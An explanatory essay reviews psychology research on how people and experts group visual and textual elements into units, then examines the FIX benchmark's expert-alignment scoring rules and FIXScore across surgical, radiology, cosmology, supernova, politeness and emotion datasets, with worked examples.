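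Duncan (1984), in *Selective Attention and the Organization of Visual Information*, tested whether objects also determine what people notice. For a fraction of a second, observers saw a small box with a line drawn through it. The box was short or tall and had a gap in its left or right side. The line was dotted or dashed and leaned left or right. Observers could report two properties of the same object, such as the height of the box and the side of its gap, about as accurately as one. They made more mistakes when the two properties belonged to different objects, such as the height of the box and the tilt of the line. Distance can't explain the difference, because the box and the line were in nearly the same place. The observers apparently attended to a whole object and took in its properties together.

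In *Shifting Visual Attention Between Objects and Locations*, Egly, Driver and Rafal (1994) showed people two rectangles side by side and briefly brightened one end of one of them. People then detected a target at the other end of that rectangle only about a hundredth of a second faster than a target in the second rectangle, although both were equally far from the brightened end. In *How Prevalent Is Object-Based Attention?*, Pilz and colleagues (2012) analysed observers individually and found a reliable effect in only a small minority.

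People also seem to divide objects into parts. Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, erased pieces of line drawings of everyday objects. People could usually name the object if the corners where its parts meet were still visible, but mostly couldn't if those corners were erased, even though a similar amount of the drawing was left.

These experiments are a fairly good reason to prefer regions to pixels. They are a weaker reason to prefer experts' regions, because the cues that Wertheimer described work on everyone and need no knowledge of the subject. A person who has never studied anatomy could probably see the liver as one thing in a surgical frame, since it is a large area of similar colour. The hepatocystic triangle is different. It is a space between other structures, and a layperson has little reason to see it as a thing at all. (LIME's super-pixels have the same limitation,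 and how well such algorithms do is a separate question.)

### Phrases in text

The evidence about text is more disputed. In *The Psychological Reality of Linguistic Segments*, Fodor and Bever (1965) played people recorded sentences that each contained a click, then asked them where the click had been. People tended to misplace it towards the boundary between two major phrases, as if they heard each phrase as a unit.

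A pause or a change of tone at the boundary might have caused this, so Garrett, Bever and Fodor (1966), in *The Active Use of Grammar in Speech Perception*, removed the difference in sound. They compared sentences such as "In her hope of marrying, Anna was surely impractical" and "Your hope of marrying Anna was surely impractical", using the same recording for the words the two share. The main boundary comes before "Anna" in the first sentence and after it in the second, and where people reported hearing the click moved with it.

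Reber and Anderson (1970), in *The Perception of Clicks in Linguistic and Nonlinguistic Messages*, raised a more serious objection. They asked people to locate very faint clicks in sentences that had none, and people still tended to choose the phrase boundary. People may guess the boundary when they are unsure. In that case, the experiments show that listeners know where phrases begin and end, but not that they hear each phrase as a unit.

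Arnon and Snider (2010), in *More than Words: Frequency Effects for Multi-Word Phrases*, measured how quickly people decided whether strings of words were possible phrases in English. People accepted "don't have to worry" faster than "don't have to wait". The first phrase is more common, although the researchers had matched the pairs for how common their separate words and shorter sequences were. One explanation is that people store frequent phrases whole, much as they store words. Baayen, Hendrix and Ramscar (2013), in *Sidestepping the Combinatorial Explosion*, used a computer model to show that another explanation is possible. The model also did better on frequent phrases, even though it had no stored phrases and only learned associations between pieces of words and meanings.

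Memory experiments give clearer results, at least for word pairs that people have deliberately learned. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* summarises a study by Chen and Cowan in which people who couldn't silently rehearse a list recalled about three chunks from it, whether each chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair. But in other tests, where people had to recall lists in exact order, the limit depended on the number of words, and they did about equally well with eight single words and with four pairs.

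People also learn to group things that have no meaning. In *From Dionysius Emerges Apollo* (Wu, 2025), participants responded to long sequences of signals and adapted to the short patterns that kept recurring. Frequency alone can therefore create a unit, so a string that people process quickly may not be a unit of understanding. For example, "don't have to" is very common but would explain little about why a model found a message rude.

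Research on phrases also supports only some of the groups that experts use in text. A phrase is a run of neighbouring words, but an expert group can include words that are far apart. In "Sorry, I broke it, my apologies", "Sorry" and "my apologies" both belong to a category that politeness researchers use, apology. No experiment on clicks or reading speed suggests that an ordinary reader would combine them.

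### How experts' units differ

Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, studied people who were experts on either dogs or birds. Most people recognise a picture fastest at a middle level of detail. For example, they confirm that an animal is a bird faster than they confirm that it is a robin. The experts did the same outside their own field, but within it they were as fast with the specific name as with the general one, and they could list many more features that distinguish one species or breed from another. Since each person was an expert on one kind of animal and close to a novice on the other, general intelligence or quickness can't explain the difference.

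This experiment was about categories, but an expert feature is a group of elements. *A Unified Account of Concepts and Chunks* (Singaravadivelan and Langley, 2026) defines a concept as covering a set of things or situations with something in common, and a chunk as covering a particular arrangement of parts. For example, the concept "robin" covers all robins, and a chunk could cover the arrangement of a robin's red breast below its brown head. Psychologists have mostly studied concepts and chunks separately, according to the paper. Tanaka and Taylor's experts probably used such arrangements to tell birds apart, but we can't tell which ones from the speed of their answers.

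Studies of radiologists come closer to showing what experts take from an image. Myles-Worsley, Johnston and Simons (*The Influence of Expertise on X-Ray Image Processing*, 1988) showed chest X-rays to people with different amounts of training, then tested which ones they recognised. Memory for abnormal X-rays improved with experience, until the most experienced radiologists remembered them as well as faces, but memory for normal X-rays got worse with experience and fell to the level of guessing. Training seems to have taught the radiologists to ignore medically irrelevant variation that beginners still notice.

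It isn't clear that experts understand images region by region. In *Interpreting Chest Radiographs without Visual Search*, Kundel and Nodine (1975) showed radiologists X-rays for a fifth of a second, too briefly for them to move their eyes around the image. The radiologists still detected about 70% of the abnormalities, compared with 97% when they could look for as long as they wanted. Kundel and Nodine proposed that an expert begins with an impression of the whole image and then checks details. That first impression has no specific location in the image, so a mask can't mark it.

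Because of these differences, the second property of an expert feature refers to experts' knowledge rather than to what people in general find natural. Specialists may need finer groups than those that suit laypeople, and may use groups that mean nothing to laypeople.

The parts that experts group together can also be scattered. Détienne's *Expert Programming Knowledge* reviews studies of how programmers understand code. In one, by Adelson (1981), novices and experts recalled lines of programs, and the order of recall showed which lines they had grouped. Novices grouped lines with the same grammatical form, while experts grouped lines that worked together to do one job.

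For example, a program that averages a list of numbers has to count them. The line "Count:=0" sets the counter to zero at the start, and "Count:=Count+1", which may come many lines later, adds one for each number. An experienced programmer recognises both lines as parts of a single plan and expects the second after seeing the first. Soloway and Ehrlich (1984) tested such expectations by deleting one line from a program and asking people to fill it in. Some of the programs followed the usual plans and others broke them. Experts did better than novices overall, but their performance dropped more on the unusual programs, where they often filled in the line that would have been right in a conventional program. Familiar units can therefore lead an expert to see what is normally there, even when the program in front of them is different.

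Détienne treats the question as open. Adelson's experts also grouped lines that followed similar procedures. This fits a rival theory that programmers first work out the order in which a program runs, and only then what its parts are for.

Units in chess can be scattered too. Chase and Simon identified 18 strong attacks in the positions they had shown the master, most of them aimed at the opponent's king. In 11 of these, the master had put at least two of the attacking pieces in the same chunk. Such pieces often have no direct relation on the board but share a target. An algorithm that joins only neighbouring elements would miss groups like these, but a mask could easily represent them in both examples.

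### When new units make things harder

The studies so far tested units that people already knew, but an explanation may introduce units that are new to its reader. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested new units in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, using sets of "if-then" rules that stood for a model's reasoning.

The rules described the preferences of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A system recommended food in one version and medicine in the other. Participants saw the rules and some facts about an alien, such as its symptoms. They then worked out what the system would recommend, checked a given recommendation, or said whether changing one fact would make a difference. The researchers recruited 900 online workers, 150 for each of six experiments, and kept 367. They dropped most of the others for failing the practice questions.

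To make the rules more complex, some experiments increased the number of lines from 2 to 5 or 10. Others increased the number of intermediate concepts, each standing for a combination of facts, from 1 to 3 or 5. In an example from an earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an alien that is checking the news or coughing counts as "windy", and a later rule determines what to recommend to a windy alien. The table shows how each change affected the time people took to answer correctly.

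| Change to the rules | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more intermediate concept | +6.0 seconds | +5.9 seconds |
| One more line | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 second |
| One more item in each recommendation | +2.4 seconds | +1.6 seconds |
| Concepts written out in full each time instead of named | −13.0 seconds | −7.9 seconds |

Adding a concept slowed people about as much as adding five or six lines. Naming the concepts also slowed them, although Lage and colleagues had expected names to help. People were faster when a rule spelled out "checking the news or coughing" every time than when they had to look up "windy". None of the changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they had told people to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty showed up as extra time.

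The comparison between concepts and lines isn't quite fair, which weakens the suggestion that a longer list of simple elements may be easier to follow than a shorter list of compound ones. That suggestion would count against explanations built from groups. In their fuller account of the experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) say they designed the questions so that people had to use every concept to reach the answer. Each new concept therefore added a step of reasoning, while an irrelevant extra line only added something to skim. The two effects also come from separate experiments with different participants.

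The concepts were also unfamiliar. Nothing connects the news, coughing and wind, so participants had to learn each definition and apply it within about a minute. Smith's volunteers had similarly spent only five or ten minutes learning a new code for binary digits, and they also gained less than expected. Smith himself came close to the predicted gains, but only after long practice. Lage and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with more familiar concepts. They cite one study, by Schmid and colleagues (2016), in which intermediate concepts that people could recognise sometimes made logical programs faster to follow.

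Their result is therefore best read as the effect of having to learn a new unit. A surgeon learned the gallbladder and the hepatocystic triangle years ago, and should lose little time when an explanation mentions them. For a patient who reads the same explanation, "hepatocystic triangle" is more like "windy", a unit they still have to learn. The surgeon would also have to learn a group of pixels that an algorithm had found useful but that matched nothing in anatomy.

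## What counts as agreement with expert knowledge?

A surgeon can tell at a glance whether a group of pixels matches anything in anatomy. Benchmark designers need to evaluate thousands of groups without asking a surgeon about each one, so they must first put surgeons' knowledge into a form that a computer can apply. Jin and colleagues do this in two ways. An explicit expert feature comes with an annotation, such as an outline of the gallbladder, and a program measures how well a proposed group overlaps with it. For implicit expert features, which have no annotations, experts help to write a rule that can score any group, and groups that score highly count as expert features.

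Either way, the result is the benchmark's ExpertAlign function, written ExpertAlign(*ĝ*, *x*) for a proposed group *ĝ* on an input *x*. Each of the six datasets has its own version, and these versions differ a good deal in how much expert knowledge they contain. The benchmark combines the group scores into one number in the same way for every dataset.

### What annotations and rules cost

Only the surgical images and the chest X-rays have annotations. The researchers explain on their blog, DebugML, that annotations are expensive.

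A larger project on the same operation gives an idea of the expense. In *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge*, Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues (2025) had surgeons rate 1,000 videos of gallbladder removal. Of the 106 potential annotators they contacted, 77 dropped out, seven failed the training and two were ineligible, leaving 20. According to SAGES, the American surgical society that ran the project, collecting the videos took over three years, and one company contributed about $90,000 worth of software and technical support. For each video, a surgeon judged whether the view met each of three criteria, once every five seconds and again for the video as a whole. Drawing around the organs in as many frames would presumably take longer.

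Writing a rule takes some meetings with experts, but the rule can then score inputs that no expert has seen. It captures only what experts think good features have in common, whereas an annotation records what they see in a particular image. Jin and colleagues call their implicit features "by no means comprehensive". They intend both kinds of features for testing methods, not for training them.

### Organs in gallbladder surgery

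To remove a gallbladder, the surgeon has to cut the cystic duct, which connects the gallbladder to the common bile duct, without injuring the common bile duct. The two ducts are easy to confuse. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026) describes a 2003 analysis of 252 bile duct injuries, in which 97% came mainly from a visual illusion that made the common bile duct look like the cystic duct.

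Surgeons guard against this with the "critical view of safety", three conditions to meet before cutting. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) lists them: the surgeon clears the hepatocystic triangle, separates the lower third of the gallbladder from the cystic plate (the surface that attaches it to the liver), and confirms that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder. Those two should be the cystic duct and the artery that supplies the gallbladder, so a third structure means the surgeon may have misread the anatomy.

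The organ outlines in the FIX collection come from an earlier project led by the surgeon Amin Madani. Three surgeons marked the liver, the gallbladder and the hepatocystic triangle on each frame, and a fourth, a specialist in liver and bile duct surgery, reviewed their work, as *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy* describes. If *G*\*(*x*) is the set of outlines for frame *x*, the score of a proposed group is its best intersection over union (IoU) with any of them:

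ExpertAlign(*ĝ*, *x*) = max over *g*\* in *G*\*(*x*) of |*ĝ* ∩ *g*\*| / |*ĝ* ∪ *g*\*|

Suppose the gallbladder covers 30,000 pixels and the liver 100,000. A proposed group has 40,000 pixels, with 25,000 on the gallbladder and 15,000 on the liver. Its IoU is 25,000/45,000, or 0.56, with the gallbladder, and 15,000/125,000, or 0.12, with the liver. Under the rule, the group's score is the higher number, 0.56. A group that contained all of both organs and nothing else would score 0.77 from its overlap with the liver, although a surgeon would hardly want the two organs merged.

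Specialists drew these outlines on the actual frames, so this setting is the most likely to contain expert knowledge, but the outlines cover only part of what surgeons look for. *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* lists eight structures that researchers have trained software to find during this operation, including the cystic duct, its artery and the common bile duct. The FIX collection has no outlines for these three. A group that picked out the cystic duct perfectly would therefore score low, even though mistaking another duct for it is the classic cause of injury.

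The outline of the hepatocystic triangle raises a different problem because it contains both safe and dangerous areas, which the model is supposed to tell apart. According to the same review, the safe or "Go" zone is the part of the triangle near the lower edge of the gallbladder, and the "No-Go" zone includes the deeper part. An explanation could correctly point to the triangle and still leave the surgeon unsure which part it referred to. The rule also treats all pixels alike, so straying over the outer edge of the liver counts against an explanation as much as straying the same distance towards the bile duct.

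### Structures in chest X-rays

Radiologists usually report findings by anatomical location, so Jin and colleagues use anatomical structures as the expert features for chest X-rays. The 14 structures are the left and right collarbones, shoulder blades, lungs and lung roots, plus the heart, the aorta, the diaphragm, the spine, the mediastinum (the space between the lungs) and the "weasand", an old word for the gullet or windpipe. The scoring rule is best IoU, as for surgery.

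However, a pretrained model drew the outlines, not radiologists. Jin and colleagues used it to outline the structures in all 28,868 X-rays because they couldn't find a dataset with both diagnoses and outlines. A high score therefore means that a group matches another neural network's outlines. Radiologists' knowledge affects the score through the list of structures, and indirectly through whatever outlines that network learned from. If the network misjudged the edge of the heart in an unusual chest, a group that followed the true edge would score lower than one that followed the network's mistake.

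The structures are also mostly places where disease occurs, not signs of disease. The dataset's 14 diagnoses include nodules and masses, which can be small. If a nodule takes up 1% of a lung, a group that outlines it perfectly has an IoU of only 0.01 with the lung, even though a radiologist would probably consider that group the most important one in the image.

### Voids and clusters in maps of cosmic matter

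A mass map shows how matter is spread over a patch of sky. Most matter is invisible, so astronomers infer its location from the slight distortions it causes in images of more distant galaxies. Cosmologists want to use these maps to estimate Ω_m, the share of the universe's energy density that is matter, and σ_8, which describes how strongly the density of matter fluctuates from place to place. Nobody can measure either directly, so researchers train neural networks to predict them from simulated maps, for which the true values are known. The FIX collection has 110,000 of these simulated maps, each 66 by 66 pixels.

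Cosmologists can't tell from the networks' predictions which structures in a map are important. They already have names for two kinds of structure. Voids are large regions with less matter than average, and they look dark on a map. Clusters are small and very dense, and they look like bright dots. An explanation that pointed to a void or a cluster would mean more to a cosmologist than one that pointed to a mixture of the two.

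Nobody outlined the voids and clusters. The rule instead classifies each pixel by its value. A pixel below 0 is a void pixel, and a pixel above 3σ(*x*) is a cluster pixel, where σ(*x*) is the standard deviation of the map's values. All other pixels are neither. Let *P*_v and *P*_c be the shares of a group's pixels that are void and cluster pixels. Then the rule sets the "neither" pixels aside and computes how the rest divide between the two kinds:

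*P*′_v = *P*_v / (*P*_v + *P*_c) and *P*′_c = *P*_c / (*P*_v + *P*_c)

Purity = ½ (2 + *P*′_v log₂ *P*′_v + *P*′_c log₂ *P*′_c)

Ratio = *P*_v + *P*_c

ExpertAlign = Purity × Ratio

The two terms with logarithms add up to minus the entropy, a measure of how mixed the group is. They come to 0 if all the void and cluster pixels are of one kind, and to −1 if half are of each kind. Ratio is the share of the group that is either void or cluster. The table applies the formula to four imaginary groups of 100 pixels. (Jin and colleagues describe an even mixture as having a purity of 0, but the formula they print gives 0.5.)

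| Void pixels | Cluster pixels | Neither | Purity | Ratio | ExpertAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 | 0 | 40 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.59 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |

The third group is the same as the second except that cluster pixels replace 20 pixels of no interest, and its score is 0.48 instead of 0.60. This fits the idea that a cosmologist can learn more from a void mixed with pixels of no interest than from one mixed with cluster pixels.

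The thresholds reflect less expert knowledge than the idea behind them. Jin and colleagues took both from earlier studies of mass maps, so they are conventions of the field, but the cut-off for clusters could easily have been slightly different. If a map's values followed a bell curve, the cut-off of three standard deviations above the average would select about six of its 4,356 pixels, while a cut-off of two and a half would select about 27. Real maps don't follow a bell curve, but the number of cluster pixels would still depend heavily on the cut-off.

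If σ(*x*) is calculated separately for each map, as the notation suggests, the cut-off also changes from map to map. In maps where matter fluctuates more, the standard deviation is larger, so a pixel has to be brighter to count as part of a cluster. The same concentration of matter could therefore count as a cluster in a smooth universe but not in a lumpy one. This makes the definition slightly awkward, because the model's task is to estimate how much matter fluctuates.

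The definition of a void is even looser. Cosmologists describe voids as large regions, but the rule applies to each pixel separately, and a pixel slightly below average counts as much as an almost empty one. A hundred below-average pixels scattered across the map would get the same perfect score as a hundred from the middle of a real void.

### Stretches of supernova brightness

The supernova dataset imitates a survey that photographs the same patch of sky repeatedly through several colour filters. Each reading has a time, a filter, a brightness and an error estimate. A model has to classify each object as one of 14 kinds from a series of these readings. Astronomers want to know which periods matter most for the classification, because that would help them decide when to observe an object.

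In this setting, a stretch of readings counts as interpretable if the brightness in one filter changes along a straight line and there are few gaps in the data. The rule is

ExpertAlign(*ĝ*, *x*) = max over filters *w* of *p*(*ĝ*, *x*_w) · *d*(*ĝ*, *x*_w)

where *x*_w is the part of the series that belongs to filter *w*. To get *p*, a program fits a straight line to the readings and counts the share that the line matches to within a set multiple of their error. To get *d*, it divides the period into time steps and counts the share with at least one reading. If the line matches 8 out of 10 readings, and 15 out of 20 time steps contain data, the score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

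The penalty for gaps makes sense, since an astronomer can't learn much from a period without observations. The straight line is harder to defend, because a horizontal line is also straight, and so a period in which the brightness doesn't change can get a perfect score. A group that includes both the rise and the fall of an explosion fits a line badly, although the peak between them is the most conspicuous part of the event. Jin and colleagues seem to recognise this elsewhere in their paper, where they decide how many groups a method may propose by assuming that a series has at most three humps, each with a peak and a trough, and so at most six distinct expert features. Noisy readings also fit more easily than precise ones, because their larger errors allow the line to pass further from them.

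### Words of politeness and emotion

The politeness dataset has 22,800 snippets of conversation between Wikipedia editors. Native speakers of English, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese rated the snippets from very rude to very polite. Experts contribute the politeness lexicons, which have categories such as gratitude and apology.

The rule could simply have checked whether the words in a group are on the same list. Instead, it uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to words so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. Jin and colleagues average the embeddings of all the words in a category to get a centre *c*, and collect the centres in a set *C*. A group's score is its average cosine similarity to the nearest centre, where a cosine of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction:

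ExpertAlign(*ĝ*, *x*) = max over *c* in *C* of (1/|*ĝ*|) · Σ cos(embedding(*w*), *c*), summed over the words *w* in *ĝ*

Suppose "sorry" and "apologies" have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the centre for apology. Together they score 0.85. Adding "broke", with a similarity of 0.4, lowers the score to 0.7.

Embeddings allow the rule to credit words that the experts forgot to list, such as "regret", but also words that no expert would have listed. One of the high-alignment groups that Jin and colleagues give as examples consists of "spellchecker", "vandalized", "little" and "slower". These may resemble the lexicon's negative words, but it is hard to see a theory of politeness in them. As written, the formula also scores each word without its context, so "sorry" gets the same credit in "I'm sorry" as in "a sorry excuse for an edit".

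For the emotion dataset, the expert knowledge is a theory, the psychologist James Russell's map of emotions from 1980. Russell placed emotions on a circle, and called its unpleasant-to-pleasant axis valence and its calm-to-excited axis arousal. To place words on this circle, Jin and colleagues chose five emotions for each end of each axis, for example "happy" and "delighted" for the pleasant end. They embedded sentences such as "I feel happy", averaged the results to fix the four ends, and then projected the words of a Reddit comment onto the same plane. The circle has a radius of 1. Two averages describe a group:

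Signal = the average distance of its words from the circle

Relatedness = the average distance between its words

ExpertAlign = tanh(exp(−Signal × Relatedness))

Despite their names, both quantities are better when they are small. A low Signal means that the words are emotional, and a low Relatedness means that they express similar emotions. The rule multiplies the two, so if either is zero, the other makes no difference. Suppose "happy" and "miserable" lie exactly on the circle, on opposite sides. Their Signal is 0, so the product is 0 and the pair gets the highest score that the printed formula allows, about 0.76. Any set of words that share a single point also gets this score, even if that point is far from the circle. This may be why the examples of high-scoring groups for this dataset include "I", "someone" and "you", which are close in meaning but aren't about emotion.

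Russell's circle is also only one account of emotion. It places fear and anger close together because both are unpleasant, excited states, but the dataset has separate labels for them among its 27. A psychologist who thinks of emotions as distinct kinds might want a different rule.

### Whose knowledge counts

Expert knowledge can vary between cultures, and politeness is the clearest example. Jin and colleagues cite research that politeness in Japan often involves acknowledging other people's place, while in Spanish-speaking countries it centres on mutual respect. They therefore use a separate lexicon for each language. A group of words that is an expert feature in one language may not be one when translated into another.

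Definitions also change within a field. Surgeons once used Calot's triangle, whose upper border was the artery to the gallbladder. Cosma and colleagues explain that the hepatocystic triangle used today extends up to the underside of the liver. Two surgeons who learned different definitions could outline different areas on the same frame, and each outline would be correct under the definition that surgeon learned.

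Even specialists who share a definition draw different outlines, and several recent studies have measured the difference. Most report the Dice score, which is twice the overlap of two outlines divided by the sum of their sizes. A Dice score *D* converts to an IoU of *D*/(2 − *D*), although the conversion is only approximate for average scores.

For *BAT-RM* (2026), seven oncologists outlined organs and treatment areas on scans of 100 patients with cervical cancer. In *Accelerating MRI Colon Volume Measurements and Reducing Inter-Observer Variation through Automatic Segmentation* (2026), two raters outlined the colon. *ImageCAS-X* (2026) compares outlines of the heart's arteries made within one team, then compares them with those of an earlier team that divided the arteries into the same 18 segments.

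| What people outlined | Reported overlap | As IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Pelvic organs and treatment areas, seven oncologists | IoU 0.961 | 0.96 |
| Heart arteries, within one team | Dice 0.928 | 0.87 |
| Colon, two raters | Dice 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Heart arteries, new team and earlier team | Dice 0.418 | 0.26 |

The oncologists probably agreed almost perfectly partly because they followed shared guidelines and because some of their categories, such as the whole body, the bladder and the heads of the thigh bones, have clear edges. Arteries are thin, so a small difference in width changes the overlap a lot. The two teams agreed much better about the course of the arteries, with a score of 0.78 for the centre lines. *ImageCAS-X* attributes the low overlap to the poorer quality of the earlier outlines, and may well be right. But if the earlier outlines had been used as the standard, the better ones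 would have scored about 0.26.

Averaging agreement over a whole dataset can obscure complete disagreement about single images. *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?* (2025) covers 2,394 photographs of skin lesions that several people had outlined. For 818 of them, the average Dice score between annotators was above 0.90, but for 23 it was 0, meaning the outlines didn't overlap at all. Annotators also tended to agree more about benign lesions than about malignant ones, where an explanation presumably matters more.

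Software can match one expert more closely than a second expert does. In *Benchmarking of Deep Learning Methods for Generic MRI Multi-Organ Abdominal Segmentation* (2025), two experts' outlines of livers with cancer were 15.7 millimetres apart on a measure of the distance between boundaries, and every automatic method came closer than that to the first expert. Beyond that point, a better score may mean only that a method has learned the habits of the person who drew the outlines, rather than more about livers.

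High agreement doesn't always indicate shared knowledge either. The two raters who outlined colons by hand had average Dice scores of at least 0.83 for every part of the colon. When they instead corrected outlines drawn by software, their scores rose above 0.93. Some of that increase may reflect better outlines, but two people who start from the same outline also tend to leave the same parts unchanged. The chest X-rays are an extreme case because one network drew every outline, so there was no second set to compare.

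For gallbladder surgery, the best evidence concerns judgements about whole videos. *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) analysed 700 of the videos that Alapatt and colleagues had collected. Three of the 20 trained surgeons judged whether each video met all three conditions of the critical view of safety. The three agreed on 464 videos and split on the other 236, or about a third. Of the 495 videos that the majority failed, 135 were passed by one rater. The surgeons had all studied the same protocol, and the conditions themselves are not in dispute. In a smaller dataset that Xiang and colleagues also examined, one lenient annotator was responsible for 18 of the 20 disputed cases.

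Surgeons' outlines of safe and dangerous areas have a related problem. Laplante, Namazi and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of an artificial intelligence platform*, asked six surgeons to draw the safe (Go) and dangerous (No-Go) zones on 47 frames, and combined the drawings into a consensus according to how many surgeons had marked each pixel. A model's zones matched the consensus with a Dice score of 0.80 for the dangerous zone but only 0.58 for the safe one. The lower score could reflect the model's mistakes or some disagreement among the surgeons about the safe zone.

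Jin and colleagues anticipate the objection. They say they chose features that are "generally non-controversial and well-accepted" among experts in each field, accept that this may not hold everywhere, and leave conflicting opinions to future work. This is a reasonable answer for the surgical organs, since no surgeon doubts that the gallbladder is a meaningful unit. But the critical view of safety is at least as widely accepted, and surgeons still disagreed about a third of the videos. Experts can accept a feature in general and still disagree about where it is in a particular image, and the explicit rule tests its location. If two surgeons' outlines of an organ typically have an IoU of 0.8, then the difference between a score of 0.8 and a perfect score is little evidence of how well a method captures anatomy.

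The explicit rule could allow for some disagreement with little change, because it already scores a group by its best match among several outlines. If the set *G*\*(*x*) contained the outlines of two surgeons, a group would get full marks for matching either one. Scores would then rise gradually as surgeons were added, even if the groups stayed the same. Averaging a group's scores over the surgeons would avoid this, but no group could then get full marks on a frame where the surgeons disagreed. *T-FIX*, the later benchmark for written explanations, lets each expert substitute their own criteria, so a score measures agreement with a particular expert.

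## How is a candidate feature scored, and does the score test both properties?

The ExpertAlign rules score one group at a time, but a method for finding features usually proposes many groups for the same image or text. Some may match an organ, and others may match nothing. The groups may also overlap or leave out parts of the input. Jin and colleagues therefore combine all the groups' scores into one number, the FIXScore, in the same way for all six datasets.

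An expert feature has to group related elements and agree with expert knowledge, so a good score should fall when a method fails at either. The FIXScore mostly does this when organs are outlined, though it has some gaps. For politeness and maps of cosmic matter, it tests only agreement with experts, so a method that does no grouping can score as well as one that finds every expert feature.

### From groups to one number

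The calculation starts with a single low-level feature, such as pixel *i*. A program collects all the proposed groups that contain this pixel, a set written *Ĝ*[*i*], and averages their ExpertAlign scores. If no group contains the pixel, it gets 0. Jin and colleagues call the result FeatureAlign:

FeatureAlign(*i*, *Ĝ*, *x*) = (1/|*Ĝ*[*i*]|) · Σ ExpertAlign(*ĝ*, *x*), summed over the groups *ĝ* in *Ĝ*[*i*]

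The FIXScore is the average of this number over all *d* low-level features:

FIXScore(*Ĝ*, *x*) = (1/*d*) · Σ FeatureAlign(*i*, *Ĝ*, *x*), summed over *i* = 1, …, *d*

Suppose surgeons have outlined organ A (40 pixels) and organ B (20 pixels) in an image of 100 pixels. The other 40 pixels are unlabeled background. As with the surgical images, a group's ExpertAlign is its highest intersection over union (IoU) with either organ. The table shows the FIXScore of four sets of groups.

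| Proposed groups | Calculation | FIXScore |
|---|---|---|
| Organ A and organ B, outlined exactly | (40 × 1 + 20 × 1) / 100 | 0.60 |
| Organ A with 10 background pixels, and half of organ B | (50 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.5) / 100 | 0.45 |
| The whole image as one group | (100 × 0.4) / 100 | 0.40 |
| 100 groups of one pixel each | (40 × 0.025 + 20 × 0.05) / 100 | 0.02 |

In the second row, the group around organ A has 50 pixels and contains all 40 of the organ's pixels, so its IoU is 40/50, or 0.8. Half of organ B has an IoU of 10/20 with the whole organ. The whole image has an IoU of 0.4 with organ A and 0.2 with organ B, and the rule takes the higher number. A single pixel of organ A has an IoU of 1/40 with that organ, and a single background pixel scores 0.

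The score averages over each pixel's groups so that useless groups lower it. If each pixel instead received the ExpertAlign of its best group, a method could get the highest score available by proposing every possible mask, since the right ones would be among them. With averaging, all 2^100 masks together would score only about 0.29 in the image above, because a typical mask contains half of each organ and half of the background.

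The table uses a shortcut that works when groups don't overlap. Each group adds its size times its ExpertAlign, divided by *d*, to the method's score. The shortcut makes it easy to see which mistakes lower that score most.

In the second row, for example, the exact outline of organ A would contribute 40 × 1 = 40 before the division by 100. The outline with 10 extra background pixels also contributes 50 × 0.8 = 40, because the extra pixels lower the group's own score by the same factor as they enlarge the group. Even if the group included all 40 background pixels, it would contribute 80 × 0.5 = 40. The whole drop from 0.60 to 0.45 comes from organ B, where the half outline contributes 5 instead of 20.

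A group that leaves out half of an organ therefore loses three quarters of the credit for that organ, but adding unlabelled background does not lower its score. This is an odd choice for surgery. The common bile duct has no outline, and if it counts as unlabelled background, a group that runs from the gallbladder into the duct scores as well as one that stops at the gallbladder's edge.

### When the true features get full marks

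The exact outlines in the example score only 0.60, although no method could draw them better. Jin and colleagues state in their Theorem 1 that proposing exactly the annotated expert features gives a perfect FIXScore of 1 if those features together cover every low-level feature.

When the proposed groups are the annotated features themselves, each has an IoU of 1 with itself, so every group has an ExpertAlign of 1. Every pixel is in at least one group, and an average of ones is 1, so every pixel gets a FeatureAlign of 1. The average over all pixels is therefore also 1, whether or not the expert features overlap.

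The argument fails at the second step if the expert features don't cover the whole image. The 40 background pixels in the example belong to no expert feature, so they score 0. The highest score for a set of non-overlapping groups is then the share of the image that has a label, here 0.60. This is because a group's size times its IoU can't be larger than its overlap with the organ, since the union is at least as large as the group. A score of 0.45 may therefore be mediocre on one image and nearly perfect on another, depending on how much of each image the experts labelled.

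A more serious problem is that overlapping groups can score higher than the true organs. Suppose a method proposes organ B exactly, organ A with 20 of the background pixels, and organ A again with the other 20. The last two groups each have an IoU of 40/60, or 0.67, with organ A. The 80 pixels in organ A and the background therefore score 0.67, the 20 in organ B score 1, and the FIXScore is 0.73. If the method instead proposes 40 versions of organ A, each with a different background pixel added, the FIXScore rises to 0.98, because every background pixel is then in a group that is almost entirely organ A.

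The formula doesn't limit the number of groups, but Jin and colleagues calculate a maximum for each dataset in their experiments, usually about one and a half times the number of distinct expert features. For politeness, 26 lexical categories give a maximum of 40 groups. The same factor would allow three groups in an image with two organs, which is enough to produce the score of 0.73.

It isn't clear which datasets meet the theorem's condition. For the surgical images, Jin and colleagues name three structures as the expert features, but their appendix lists "background" as a fourth label. A perfect score is possible if the background counts as a feature, because every pixel then has a label. Otherwise, the highest possible score is lower and varies from frame to frame. Coverage is probably incomplete for the chest X-rays, since their 14 structures don't include the arms or the empty space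 around the body. The theorem doesn't apply to the four datasets without annotations, and Jin and colleagues mention incomplete coverage as a possible reason for the unusual range of scores on the cosmic maps.

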